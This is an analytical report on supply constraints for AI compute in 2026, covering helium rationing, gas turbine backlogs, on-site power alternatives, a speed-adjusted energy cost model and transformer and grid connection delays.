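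Earlier shortages are another reason to discount the most alarming forecasts. Kornbluth calls the 2026 shortage "5.0", and Shah counts the other four since 2006. According to The Oregon Group, an investment research firm, supply fell in 2022 and 2023 after a six-month outage at a US government plant, a fire at a Kansas gas plant, maintenance at two of Qatar's three helium plants and fires at Russian facilities. Worldwide wafer shipments still set records twice in 2022. But none of these events removed as much helium for as long as the closure of Hormuz.

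### Whether growth in AI compute hides a loss

Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year rules out a collapse in chip production, but it is much weaker evidence about production over the summer. A wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, and the finished chip then needs packaging, memory and installation in a data center. Epoch AI allows one or two quarters for installation alone. If factories made fewer wafers in June, the shortfall would therefore appear in working compute mostly in the first half of 2027.

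More helium might also have sped up growth, but only if it had gone to a factory that was short of it and was delaying the others. The most likely candidates are the Korean memory makers. Kara expected the bottleneck to appear there because they depended heavily on Qatari helium and produce much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Kornbluth expected suppliers to ration helium so that chipmakers received about 95% of their needs. If chipmakers got exactly that, had no stocks and could not save any gas, AI chip output would fall by 5%. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a stock of compute 5% below its expected path would be less than three weeks behind. This is a rough upper limit on the delay, and it would be higher if suppliers cut chipmakers' helium by more than Kornbluth expected.

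### Who went without helium

Suppliers dealt with the shortage mainly by rationing contract customers, a practice called allocation. In late March they were redirecting helium to medical imaging, chipmaking, aerospace and nuclear energy and cutting supply to other users, according to *Helium Supplies Tighten, Forcing Prioritization Toward Critical Industries* (Faulkner, 2026). Kornbluth expected hospitals and rocket companies to get everything they needed, while welders, divers and sellers of party balloons would face deeper cuts. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect no more than half of the helium it needed, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* (2026).

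A comparison of supply and demand shows why chipmakers could be protected so easily. Amounts are in millions of cubic meters a year.

| | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World supply before the war | 184 | Shah |
| World demand | 170 | Shah |
| Supply without Qatar | 121 | Calculated with Zawya's figure for Qatar |
| Chip industry's use, low estimate (10% to 15% of demand) | 17–26 | Calculated from Krugel |
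| Chip industry's use, high estimate (24% of supply) | 44 | Calculated from Kara |

Without Qatar's output, the world was 49 million cubic meters of helium a year short, but the remaining supply was still more than twice the high estimate of what chipmakers needed. If chipmakers received all they needed, other users would have had to cut their consumption by 32% to 39%. The real cuts were probably smaller, because other producers drew on stocks and Qatar resumed some output.

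These totals slightly understate the problem. Chip factories need helium that is at least 99.995% pure, and Qatar's share of this high-purity gas was larger than its share of all helium. Some chipmakers also faced rationing. For example, one of Polar Semiconductor's three helium suppliers restricted deliveries to the company.

Recycling reduced how much helium chipmakers had to buy. TSMC cited recycling rates of 80% to 90%, and Samsung recovers and purifies helium from its exhaust. A factory that recycles 80% of its helium buys 20 of every 100 units it uses. Losing 88% of those purchases would leave it about 18 units short, a much smaller gap than one would expect from the import figures.

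Substitution did little to make up for the lost helium. Neon could in principle cool wafers, but Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. Korean import prices for neon suggest a far smaller difference. The main obstacle is that neon producers could not supply nearly enough. Even on the low estimate, chipmakers use nearly 30 times as much helium by volume as they used neon in 2021.

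The clearest harm to computing may have been to hard drives, because high-capacity drives are filled with helium. Kara reported that suppliers had heavily cut deliveries to drive makers and that prices for some large drives had risen 20% to 50%. Data centers use these drives to store training data, among other things. Higher drive prices raise data centers' costs but do not reduce the number of AI chips, and developers can delete data, compress it or move it to other kinds of storage.

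VAT's difficulties suggest that a helium shortage could also affect AI more slowly, by delaying chipmaking equipment. Companies that build this equipment need helium too, probably in large part for leak testing, and suppliers may put them behind chip factories when rationing it. Late equipment would delay new factories while existing ones kept running.

### How American helium replaced Qatari helium

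The first difficulty was moving containers, because about 200 were stuck in the Middle East in March and there were few spares elsewhere. Kornbluth expected the shortage to be tightest until suppliers could get containers to places with helium to sell. He thought other sources could then replace more than half of the loss (Axios, *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies*, 2026).

Most of the replacement helium appears to have come from the United States, the world's largest producer. By October, US helium exports had risen 70% since the start of the war. Wang found in customs data that by mid-July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were already buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country. Some suppliers had prepared for this switch. Iwatani, Japan's largest helium supplier, already bought from the United States and kept stocks in both countries.

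American production probably did not rise by anything like 70%. Some suppliers were drawing down underground reserves by October, and American buyers were also short of helium. At least part of the increase in exports therefore came from stocks and from helium diverted from domestic users. Stocks can replace Qatar's supply only temporarily.

New production will take longer. Companies plan new plants in Wyoming and are exploring in the American Southwest and Minnesota, though Kornbluth considers raising money their biggest hurdle. Canada has a fifth of the world's helium reserves but produces only about 2% of the world's supply, and it sends its helium to the United States for liquefaction. Oman announced a plant that can produce 1,000 metric tons a year (MEED, *Oman LNG announces helium project*, 2026), about 9% of Qatar's 2025 production.

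The US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials on October 23. The listing gives helium producers access to more federal financing and commits the government to closer monitoring, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). The listing came almost eight months after Qatar's shutdown, so it is a poor early warning of a chip shortage. The US Geological Survey put helium on a separate list of critical minerals in 2018 and removed it in 2022, in the middle of the previous shortage.

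### What would have to fail next

The United States produced 81 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, about two-thirds of world production outside Qatar. The switch to American helium has therefore moved the main risk from one country to another. Production is also concentrated within the United States. Wyoming produces about 20% of the world's helium, mostly at ExxonMobil's LaBarge plant, which contributed to the previous shortage.

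If an accident stopped all of Wyoming's production while Qatar's was still missing, world supply would fall to about 84 million cubic meters a year, still nearly twice the high estimate of the chip industry's needs. Other users would have to give up more than half of their normal consumption, and hospitals could no longer expect full deliveries. Chipmakers might keep running if suppliers still gave them high priority, but the margin would be small after accounting for purity and transport.

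A ban on American helium exports would be more dangerous. Without Qatar and the United States, the rest of the world would have only about 40 million cubic meters a year, some of it subject to Russian and Chinese export controls. Chip factories need between 17 and 44 million, and most of the advanced ones are in Asia. They would have to compete with hospitals for almost all of the remaining supply, and even paying very high prices would not guarantee them enough. The United States has shown no sign of planning such a ban, and its own AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and South Korea. But Russia and China both restricted exports in 2026 to protect domestic buyers, and *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (Euronews, 2026) described Europe as already scrambling for supplies.

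Helium supply could also fail more slowly. If the strait stays mostly closed into 2027, suppliers could exhaust their underground reserves at about the time that Korean chipmakers use up their own stocks. The most useful warning would then be a supplier cutting deliveries to large memory makers by more than they can replace through recycling, because that would directly threaten chip output. Another rise in the spot price would be less useful, because it could mean only that balloon sellers and welders were competing for a smaller supply.

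## Gas turbines and the move to on-site power

Unlike neon and helium, which affect chip production, gas turbines affect how many AI chips have electricity to run on. By summer 2026, the American manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for turbines for delivery in 2031. American data center construction still set a record that year, partly because the grid had some capacity left and AI companies had begun to generate electricity beside their data centers. This on-site power, also called behind-the-meter power, increasingly comes from machines with shorter waiting lists.

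### How gas turbines work and who makes them

A gas turbine compresses air, burns natural gas in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft that drives a generator. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the usual sizes. Heavy-duty turbines produce roughly 400 megawatts (MW) each. Aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to generate power, produce 30 to 115 MW and can ramp up in 5 to 8 minutes. Smaller industrial turbines produce tens of megawatts.

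A combined-cycle plant adds a steam turbine that runs on the heat left in the gas turbine's exhaust. It gets the most electricity out of each unit of gas but is the slowest kind of gas plant to build. *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis article, by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), puts the time from planning to operation at four to six years in some parts of the United States.

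GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's heavy-duty turbines. Mark Nelson, an energy consultant, told Fortune that only a few companies can make the most efficient ones. A turbine becomes more efficient as its gas gets hotter, and in the most efficient turbines the gas is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades. The blades don't melt because air flowing through tiny passages inside them keeps them cool. Few foundries can cast such blades, and a new manufacturer would need years of testing before power companies trusted its turbines.

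These companies also have reason to be wary of booms. American power companies ordered huge numbers of turbines around 2000 and then canceled many of the orders when electricity prices fell. Demand slumped again in the 2010s, and in 2017 General Electric, then GE Vernova's parent, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), the industry spent much of the past decade with too much capacity.

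GE Vernova is now expanding mainly by adding equipment to its existing factories, so it will have few new buildings to close if demand collapses again. It had installed about 325 new machines by mid-2026 and expected to reach about 400 by the end of the year.

### The order books

GE Vernova reports its backlog (equipment that customers have ordered but not yet received) together with reservations for future production. The early figures in the table below come from GE Vernova (2025) and Levin's *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* (2026). The forecast comes from ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on the company's third quarter. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

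| Date | Backlog and reservations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 GW | GE Vernova |
| September 2025 | 62 GW | GE Vernova |
| December 2025 | 83 GW | Levin |
| March 2026 | 100 GW | Levin |
| June 2026 | 116 GW | Turbomachinery Magazine |
| December 2026 (forecast) | at least 130 GW | ServerNews |

Of the June 2026 total, 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were reservations, which are places in the production schedule for customers that had not yet placed a firm order. GE Vernova planned to produce 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At those rates, the firm orders will keep its factories busy until about the end of 2028. The reservations will then fill them until the spring of 2031, assuming the company makes 24 GW in 2029. This agrees with the 2031 delivery date that *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported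 in July. If customers gave up all their reservations, the queue could shorten by more than two years.

Some turbine orders may be speculative. Holbrook and colleagues found buyers who had paid deposits on turbines without having a data center site to put them on. A few of these buyers have profited by selling their places in the queue. In the clearest public example, a buyer paid 16% more than the factory price for an earlier slot, or 46% more once all costs were included.

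Data centers are only one source of demand for gas turbines. According to ServerNews, data center operators made up 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers in late 2026. Their share of the gigawatts could be larger or smaller, and the count leaves out utilities that buy turbines to supply data centers.

Mitsubishi is upgrading its turbine production to serve AI data centers. The South Korean company Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders in the United States, so buyers are willing to look beyond the three leading manufacturers.

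GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025. It shipped 3 GW in the second quarter, a rate of 12 GW a year, and is increasing output toward 20 GW a year. Price and output are rising together, which means the turbine shortage comes from growing demand, whereas the neon and helium shortages came from lost supply.

Demand may have stopped accelerating. GE Vernova's figures imply that it signed contracts for about 19 GW in the second quarter of 2026, more than six times what it shipped. It signed 52 GW in the first nine months, so it signed at most about 16 GW in the third quarter. One quarter is weak evidence, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had already warned of a temporary peak in turbine orders and noticed many more turbines for sale on the secondary market.

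### Ways around the queue

In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the lead time for a gas turbine at three to four years, up from about 18 months. But they concluded that GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's limited capacity had "proved far easier" to overcome than many had feared, because data center developers could buy other machines.

The most important of these is the piston engine, which works like a truck engine but burns natural gas. Engines range from 0.5 to 20 MW, so a large site needs hundreds of them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and will run on more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Together they can produce over 2.1 GW, which leaves a margin for cooling and for engines that are out of service. Utilities rarely want these engines, so AI companies face less competition for them than for turbines.

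Engine makers are also expanding faster than the big turbine companies. INNIO, which makes the Shackelford engines, expects to increase capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

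Some developers still use turbines, but smaller ones. Google is installing 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines at an off-grid campus in Armstrong County, Texas. Suppliers such as FTAI Power rebuild used aircraft engines as generators, which avoids the wait for new engine parts.

Fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy has received nearly all data center orders for them. Google plans to install 900 MW of Bloom's fuel cells in Wyoming. The cloud company Nebius switched from a design that burned gas to 328 MW of Bloom's fuel cells, partly because permits for them are easier to get.

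Solar panels with batteries avoid waiting for turbines and depending on a gas supply. The largest example that Holbrook and colleagues describe is still small. At a site in Sparks, Nevada, the data center developer Crusoe runs computers on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric car batteries, with the grid as backup. The site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

AI companies have also reduced the equipment they need by accepting more power interruptions. Data centers traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time, which requires spare generators. Many of Meta's newer AI data centers aim for only 99% and have no backup generators. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so an AI developer loses less from an outage than a bank would.

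By September 2026, firm orders for on-site generators to power AI had reached 75 GW, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. But these orders indicate what may be built later, and Holbrook and colleagues expected only about 3 GW of American computing equipment to be running on such plants by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and had predicted the boom, so the number of completed plants is better evidence than its enthusiasm.

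### xAI in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the first AI developer to rely heavily on on-site power. In 2024, it began operating its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, using gas turbines until the grid could supply the site.

The turbines had trouble following rapid changes in the chips' demand for power. Thousands of chips in a training run pause and restart together, so demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Those jumps can twist a generator's shaft back and forth and wear it out early. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb them.

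xAI put its second data center and the plant that powers it in different states. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border, and the turbines are across the border in Southaven, on a former power station site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. This location put the plant under Mississippi's air pollution rules instead of Shelby County, Tennessee's. That same month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need air permits if they sat on trailers and stayed for less than 12 months.

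The NAACP, a civil rights organization, says that xAI installed turbines there between August and December 2025, and that by April 2026 the site had at least 27, with at least 495 MW of capacity. If so, xAI obtained about half a gigawatt within nine months of buying the land, far sooner than it could have received a new heavy-duty turbine. In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

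The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and wants the court to order pollution controls and fines. In June the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). On October 19, the court rejected the government's attempt to end the case.

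On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She accepted that the state had told xAI about the exemption but ruled that federal law did not allow it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not shut down the turbines. It makes relying on the same exemption riskier for the next company, because a state regulator's approval may not hold up in federal court.

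### Putting a price on waiting

A company choosing a power source has to decide whether getting electricity sooner is worth a higher price. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that expresses both price and delay in dollars per kilowatt-hour.

The model assumes a data center full of Nvidia H100 chips, used only to train AI models. Eight chips with their supporting hardware draw 7.3 kW on average and 8.5 kW at most. The model then adds the power needed for cooling each hour, based on the location's climate, which brings the maximum for 100,000 chips to about 131 MW. The power system must meet the full demand in at least 99% of the hours in a year.

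The model compares four ways of doing this:

| Power source | Time until the site has power |
|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, alternating current (AC) | 2 years |
| Solar and batteries, direct current (DC) | 2 years |
| Off-grid gas turbines with diesel backup | 4 years |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state |

Gas takes four years because the turbine takes three years to arrive and construction, which cannot start without it, takes another year. The two solar designs differ in their wiring. Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, while the grid and most buildings use alternating current. A site that uses direct current throughout needs no equipment to convert power back and forth, and it loses less energy. Newkirk and colleagues found that this cuts the lifetime cost of energy by 18% on average. In West Texas, the cost falls from 33 to 27 cents per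 kilowatt-hour.

The ordinary way to calculate the cost of energy is to divide a plant's lifetime costs by the electricity it delivers, after discounting both to reflect the lower value of money in the future. The speed-adjusted version adds the value of the computing lost before the power arrives:

cost per kWh = Σ [(K + O + L) / (1 + r)^(t+0.5)] ÷ Σ [E / (1 + r)^(t+0.5)]

For each year t, K is the construction cost, O is the operating cost, L is the value of lost compute and E is the energy delivered. L is the number of idle chips times the hours they sit idle times $2.40, the hourly market price of renting an H100. The discount rate r is 7%.

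At that price, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year wastes $2.1 billion of computing. A rough calculation from the model's inputs suggests that each additional year of waiting adds somewhat less than 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, spread over the electricity the site uses in its lifetime. Grid electricity in Houston costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the wait can easily matter more than the price of the power.

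Without the adjustment, the grid is usually the cheapest option. With it, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85% of locations in the continental United States and the grid in the other 15%. The grid does best where power is cheap and connections are quick, as in East Texas and Georgia. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

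The result depends on the value of a chip's time, but it would hold even if rental prices fell considerably. In the median location, solar beats the grid as long as an hour on one chip is worth more than $1.61. The result also depends heavily on weather, because the batteries must last through the longest cloudy spell of the year. Costs were 21 cents at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at one on the foggy coast of northern California, although both get the same annual sunshine.

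The model's largest omission is piston engines and fuel cells, which AI companies are buying. Either might beat solar if it arrived within two years. The model also leaves out nuclear, wind, geothermal and combinations of sources, so it shows only that solar beats turbines and grid connections that are slow to arrive.

Several other assumptions favor solar. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can buy land without delay, although a site of this size needs hundreds or thousands of acres. They also assume a mature market for direct-current equipment, but some of the devices that protect such systems from short circuits are not yet on sale, and most electricians have trained on alternating current. The weather data slightly understate the effect of bad years. However, the model also omits the cost of upgrading the grid for a large new customer, which makes the grid look cheaper than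 it is.

A less obvious problem is that the formula calculates L, the value of lost compute, as if the owner had the chips ready and could not use them. A company that knows its power will be late can put the chips in another data center or order them later. It loses the full rental value only if power is what limits its compute everywhere it operates. If chips are scarcer than power, an unfinished data center costs the company much less.

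### A one-gigawatt example

The same inputs show how much a company should be willing to pay to avoid a year's delay. At 131 MW per 100,000 chips, a 1 GW site holds about 763,000 H100s. The electricity figures below slightly overstate the site's bill because they assume it runs at full power all year.

| Cost for a 1 GW site | Amount |
|---|---|
| Doubling the price of electricity in Houston (5.5 cents) | $0.48 billion a year |
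| Doubling the price in southeastern California (18.5 cents) | $1.6 billion a year |
| Doubling the cost of an on-site power plant | $5 billion, once |
| A year of lost compute at $2.40 per chip-hour | $16 billion, once |

The company in Houston could pay double for its electricity for 33 years before the extra cost matched the value of one year of lost compute. Even in California, it could do so for ten years. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Paying twice that would be worthwhile if the power arrived about four months sooner.

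Holbrook and colleagues put a far higher value on avoiding the delay. They estimate that a leading AI developer can earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt by selling access to its models. At that rate, the power plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. The $100 billion includes the value of the models as well as the chips, and it assumes enough customers to keep the chips busy. It is a poor guide to the value of a chip used for training, which earns nothing until later.

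The $16 billion may also be too high, since a delayed company can postpone buying some of its chips. But if a year's delay cost only a tenth as much, $1.6 billion, that would still be more than three years of doubled electricity bills in Houston.

AI companies will therefore pay almost any plausible price for power equipment that arrives sooner, even though power makes up a much larger share of their costs than neon or helium does. A 50% rise in turbine prices reflects how much they value speed and isn't evidence that any chips lack power.

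### What still delays on-site power

Money cannot remove every delay, and some of the substitutes now have queues too. Three months after SemiAnalysis judged the turbine problem easier than feared, Holbrook and colleagues listed six hurdles between an order and a working plant: financing, permits, fuel, equipment, labor and the physics of operating without a grid.

In the United States, a simple-cycle gas plant (one without a steam turbine) faces a full federal air pollution review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. A plant with good pollution controls reaches that limit for nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW, so a gigawatt plant would normally exceed it. The NAACP's estimate implies that xAI's turbines emit more than three times as much pollution per kilowatt-hour as a well-controlled plant.

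Fines alone may not deter developers. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of xAI's 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day. The computing that 495 MW can support is worth about $22 million a day at Newkirk and colleagues' rental price. An order to switch off the turbines would threaten xAI's training much more than a fine would.

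Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center campus in New Mexico that will serve OpenAI, has had trouble with permits and fuel. In November 2025 its developer applied to build two gas plants, one with 54 turbines, and promised to limit their hours so that each plant's emissions stayed just below 250 tons. State officials doubted that they could enforce such a narrow margin. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to Bloom fuel cells, which would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. In August, the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the new permit process.

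The fuel cells still need gas, and the pipeline is also late. Its contractual start date of August 15, 2026 passed before the project had an approved route. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power only in mid-2028. Developers in Texas can move faster because they need fewer approvals, and some are building pipelines themselves.

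Labor limits each technology differently. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers to assemble their high-pressure steam equipment, and the United States has only 10,200 boilermakers. Piston engines don't need boilermakers, but they need electricians, who are also in demand for building the data center itself. Fuel cells need fewer of the scarce trades, which partly explains their appeal. SemiAnalysis expects American data center construction to be 288,000 workers short in 2027.

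A plant without a grid connection must also keep its own power steady. On the grid, the spinning mass of many large generators resists sudden changes, and a short circuit draws a surge of current large enough to trip the safety breakers. Engines and turbines can provide that surge, but fuel cells, solar panels and batteries deliver much less, so sites that use them need extra equipment. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter's fuel cells would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored electricity very quickly. The largest existing installation of this kind has 58 MW.

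Every on-site plant also needs transformers and switchgear to deliver power to the chips. Grid operators and ordinary data centers are buying the same equipment, so a developer who avoids the wait for turbines may still have to wait for a transformer.

### Whether the turbine shortage has reduced compute

There is little sign that the turbine backlog had slowed the growth of AI compute by late 2026, so a forecast of a slowdown based on it would have been wrong so far. GE Vernova's order book more than doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but the world's AI compute kept growing quickly, and SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add a record 21 GW of data center capacity in 2026.

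Most new data centers still got their power from the grid, which had enough spare capacity to supply them. SemiAnalysis expected 3 GW of on-site power to be running by the end of 2026. That is about a seventh of the year's new capacity, and some of that was installed in earlier years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid's spare capacity to run out in 2027, and on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

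The substitutes have therefore not yet had to supply most of the planned on-site power. Developers want most of their on-site plants to start in 2027 and 2028, so those years will show how much of the 75 GW on order becomes working power plants. A few late projects would make little difference to the total. Project Jupiter's 1.3 GW of computing equipment is less than a tenth of what the United States was due to add in 2026, and Oracle may be able to use some of the project's chips elsewhere.

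Rising lead times for piston engines and fuel cells would be a better warning than the turbine backlog, especially if finished data centers were also standing empty. Developers would then have run out of fast alternatives, and extra generators would directly increase the number of chips in use. Longer queues for heavy-duty turbines matter less to AI companies, though they slow construction of new power plants for the grid.

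## Grid transformers and the wait for a grid connection

Most new data centers get their electricity from the grid. They need a grid connection, which requires the utility's approval and a physical link, and transformers to change the voltage. Getting either can take longer than constructing the building. In mid-2025 the average wait for a large transformer in the United States was about two and a half years, and new connections take seven to ten years in some cities. Still, there is little evidence that AI chips are sitting idle for lack of power. In spring 2026 several news outlets reported that half of the year's planned American data centers faced delay or cancellation, and blamed shortages of electrical equipment, but the forecast behind that claim did not measure equipment shortages.

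### What a transformer does

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil keeps reversing the core's magnetism, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. If the second coil has ten times as many turns as the first, it delivers ten times the voltage and a tenth of the current.

Grids use high voltages because a wire loses energy in proportion to the square of the current. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, so the wire loses a hundredth as much energy.

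Electricity passes through several transformers between a power plant and a chip. A generator step-up transformer at the plant raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. Substation transformers lower it near the customer, and a large data center often has its own substation. Pad-mounted transformers, which sit in steel cabinets outside the building, lower it further for the equipment inside. The industry calls the large high-voltage units power transformers and the small local ones distribution transformers.

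### Why production grows slowly

Manufacturers build each large transformer to a customer's specification and test it individually, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for the electrical industry. Skilled workers wind the coils, largely by hand. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills process to align its crystals so that it magnetizes easily in one direction. *Making the connection* (2025), a study by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, lists shortages of skilled labor and suitable copper wire among the limits on production.

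A single part can also delay a whole transformer. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) found that suppliers were quoting lead times of three to five years for certain bushings. These are insulated fittings for the tap changer, the switch that adjusts a transformer's voltage.

Manufacturers have also been reluctant to expand. Chopra and Boucher point out in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* that a new factory can take decades to pay for itself, and that existing ones earn more when transformers are scarce. Even so, companies have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer production since 2023, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. Siemens Energy expects its factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, to start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to open one in South Boston,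 Virginia, by 2028.

Some relief should come sooner. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of new manufacturing capacity in 2026, led by the United States. One GVA of transformers can carry roughly 1 GW. If power passes through three transformers on its way to the chips, the 21 GW of data centers that SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add in 2026 would need about 63 GVA. That is less than a third of the new capacity, although new factories take time to reach full output and utilities will want many of the transformers they make.

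### Average waits and four-year headlines

Most published figures for American lead times come from Wood Mackenzie. Christa Marshall's *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (2026) reports the firm's April 2026 update, which covers electrical equipment for data centers in general and so isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

| Date | Equipment | Lead time | Source |
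|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers, average | about 50 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | 120 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| Early 2025 | Power transformers | 138 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Early 2025 | Step-up transformers | 148 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Spring 2025 | Power transformers | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Spring 2025 | Step-up transformers | 143 weeks (144 in POWER) | Wood Mackenzie |
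| April 2026 | Data center electrical equipment | 78–156 weeks | Marshall |
| 2026 | Most power transformers | over 12 months | Rystad Energy |
| 2026 | Largest power transformers | over 24 months | Rystad Energy |

The wait for a grid transformer more than doubled between 2021 and 2024 and may have peaked in early 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that lead times had stabilized somewhat, but several of the largest manufacturers had sold their main product lines three to four years ahead.

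Headlines about four-year waits describe the slowest orders. Behr (2025), in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*, reported waits of "as long as four years" from another Wood Mackenzie study. This matches the top of the 80-to-210-week range that Chopra and Boucher found for large units in 2024. PwC analysts gave a similar figure for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine.

The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, citing Bloomberg, gives a higher maximum of five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. Wood Mackenzie found an average wait of about 24 to 30 months in 2025, during the shortage. The two sources probably describe different sizes of transformer, so combining their figures would exaggerate the change.

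Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage, and that utilities wait longer than necessary because they buy only from approved manufacturers. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. That figure excludes the time spent on the drawings, and he profits if buyers believe him. He may still be partly right about why utilities wait, since Rystad Energy's figure for most units is not far from his.

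### How much of the demand comes from AI

American demand for step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for power transformers rose 116%. Some reports give 116% as the increase for substation transformers, which Wood Mackenzie lists separately at 91%. *Mind the gap* (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske) attributes the increase in step-up transformers to renewable energy, because each new solar or wind farm needs one. The 274% figure cited in reports about AI's transformer shortage therefore has little to do with data centers.

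Wood Mackenzie's August 2025 study projected that the supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year. In September, *Making the connection* put demand 39% above supply. The two figures nearly agree, because demand 39% above supply means that supply is 28% below demand. Wood Mackenzie includes the order backlog in its September calculation, so part of the gap may be orders that buyers placed early because of the long wait.

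Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of power transformers to shrink from 7,373 units in 2025 to 1,106 in 2030, while the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers, the kind that large buildings use, grows from 27,546 units to 43,731. Part of that growth will come from the largest data centers, whose demand for pad-mounted transformers will rise from 1,573 units to 9,395, according to Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026).

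AI companies can outbid most other buyers for transformers because transformers make up so little of a data center's cost. Wood Mackenzie prices a 20-megavolt-ampere step-up transformer at $1.28 million before tariffs. Fifty of them, costing $64 million, could carry 1 GW. OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Even three sets of fifty transformers would make up less than 0.6% of the campus's cost per gigawatt.

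This advantage will shrink as AI's share of the market grows. Data centers bought less than 2% of American power equipment at the start of the decade, but Wood Mackenzie expects them to buy 40% by 2030. Outbidding other users can also hurt data centers by delaying new power supply. Chopra and Boucher estimated that transformer delays put up to 25% of the world's renewable energy projects at risk, and some of those projects would have supplied the grids that data centers use.

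### The steps of a grid connection

A developer first asks for a certain amount of power at a particular place. The grid operator then simulates the grid at peak demand to see whether the new load would overload any lines or substations, and estimates the cost of upgrades. If the developer accepts the cost, engineers design the physical connection and produce a second estimate. The developer can then sign an agreement, after which the utility builds the upgrades.

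Works in Progress puts the median time from requesting a grid connection to signing an agreement at 34 months for agreements signed in 2023. This figure comes mainly from power plants, whose queue is separate from the one for data centers but works similarly. Since 2000, developers have withdrawn 72% of their requests. Each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat the studies for projects further back in the queue, because it had assumed the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades.

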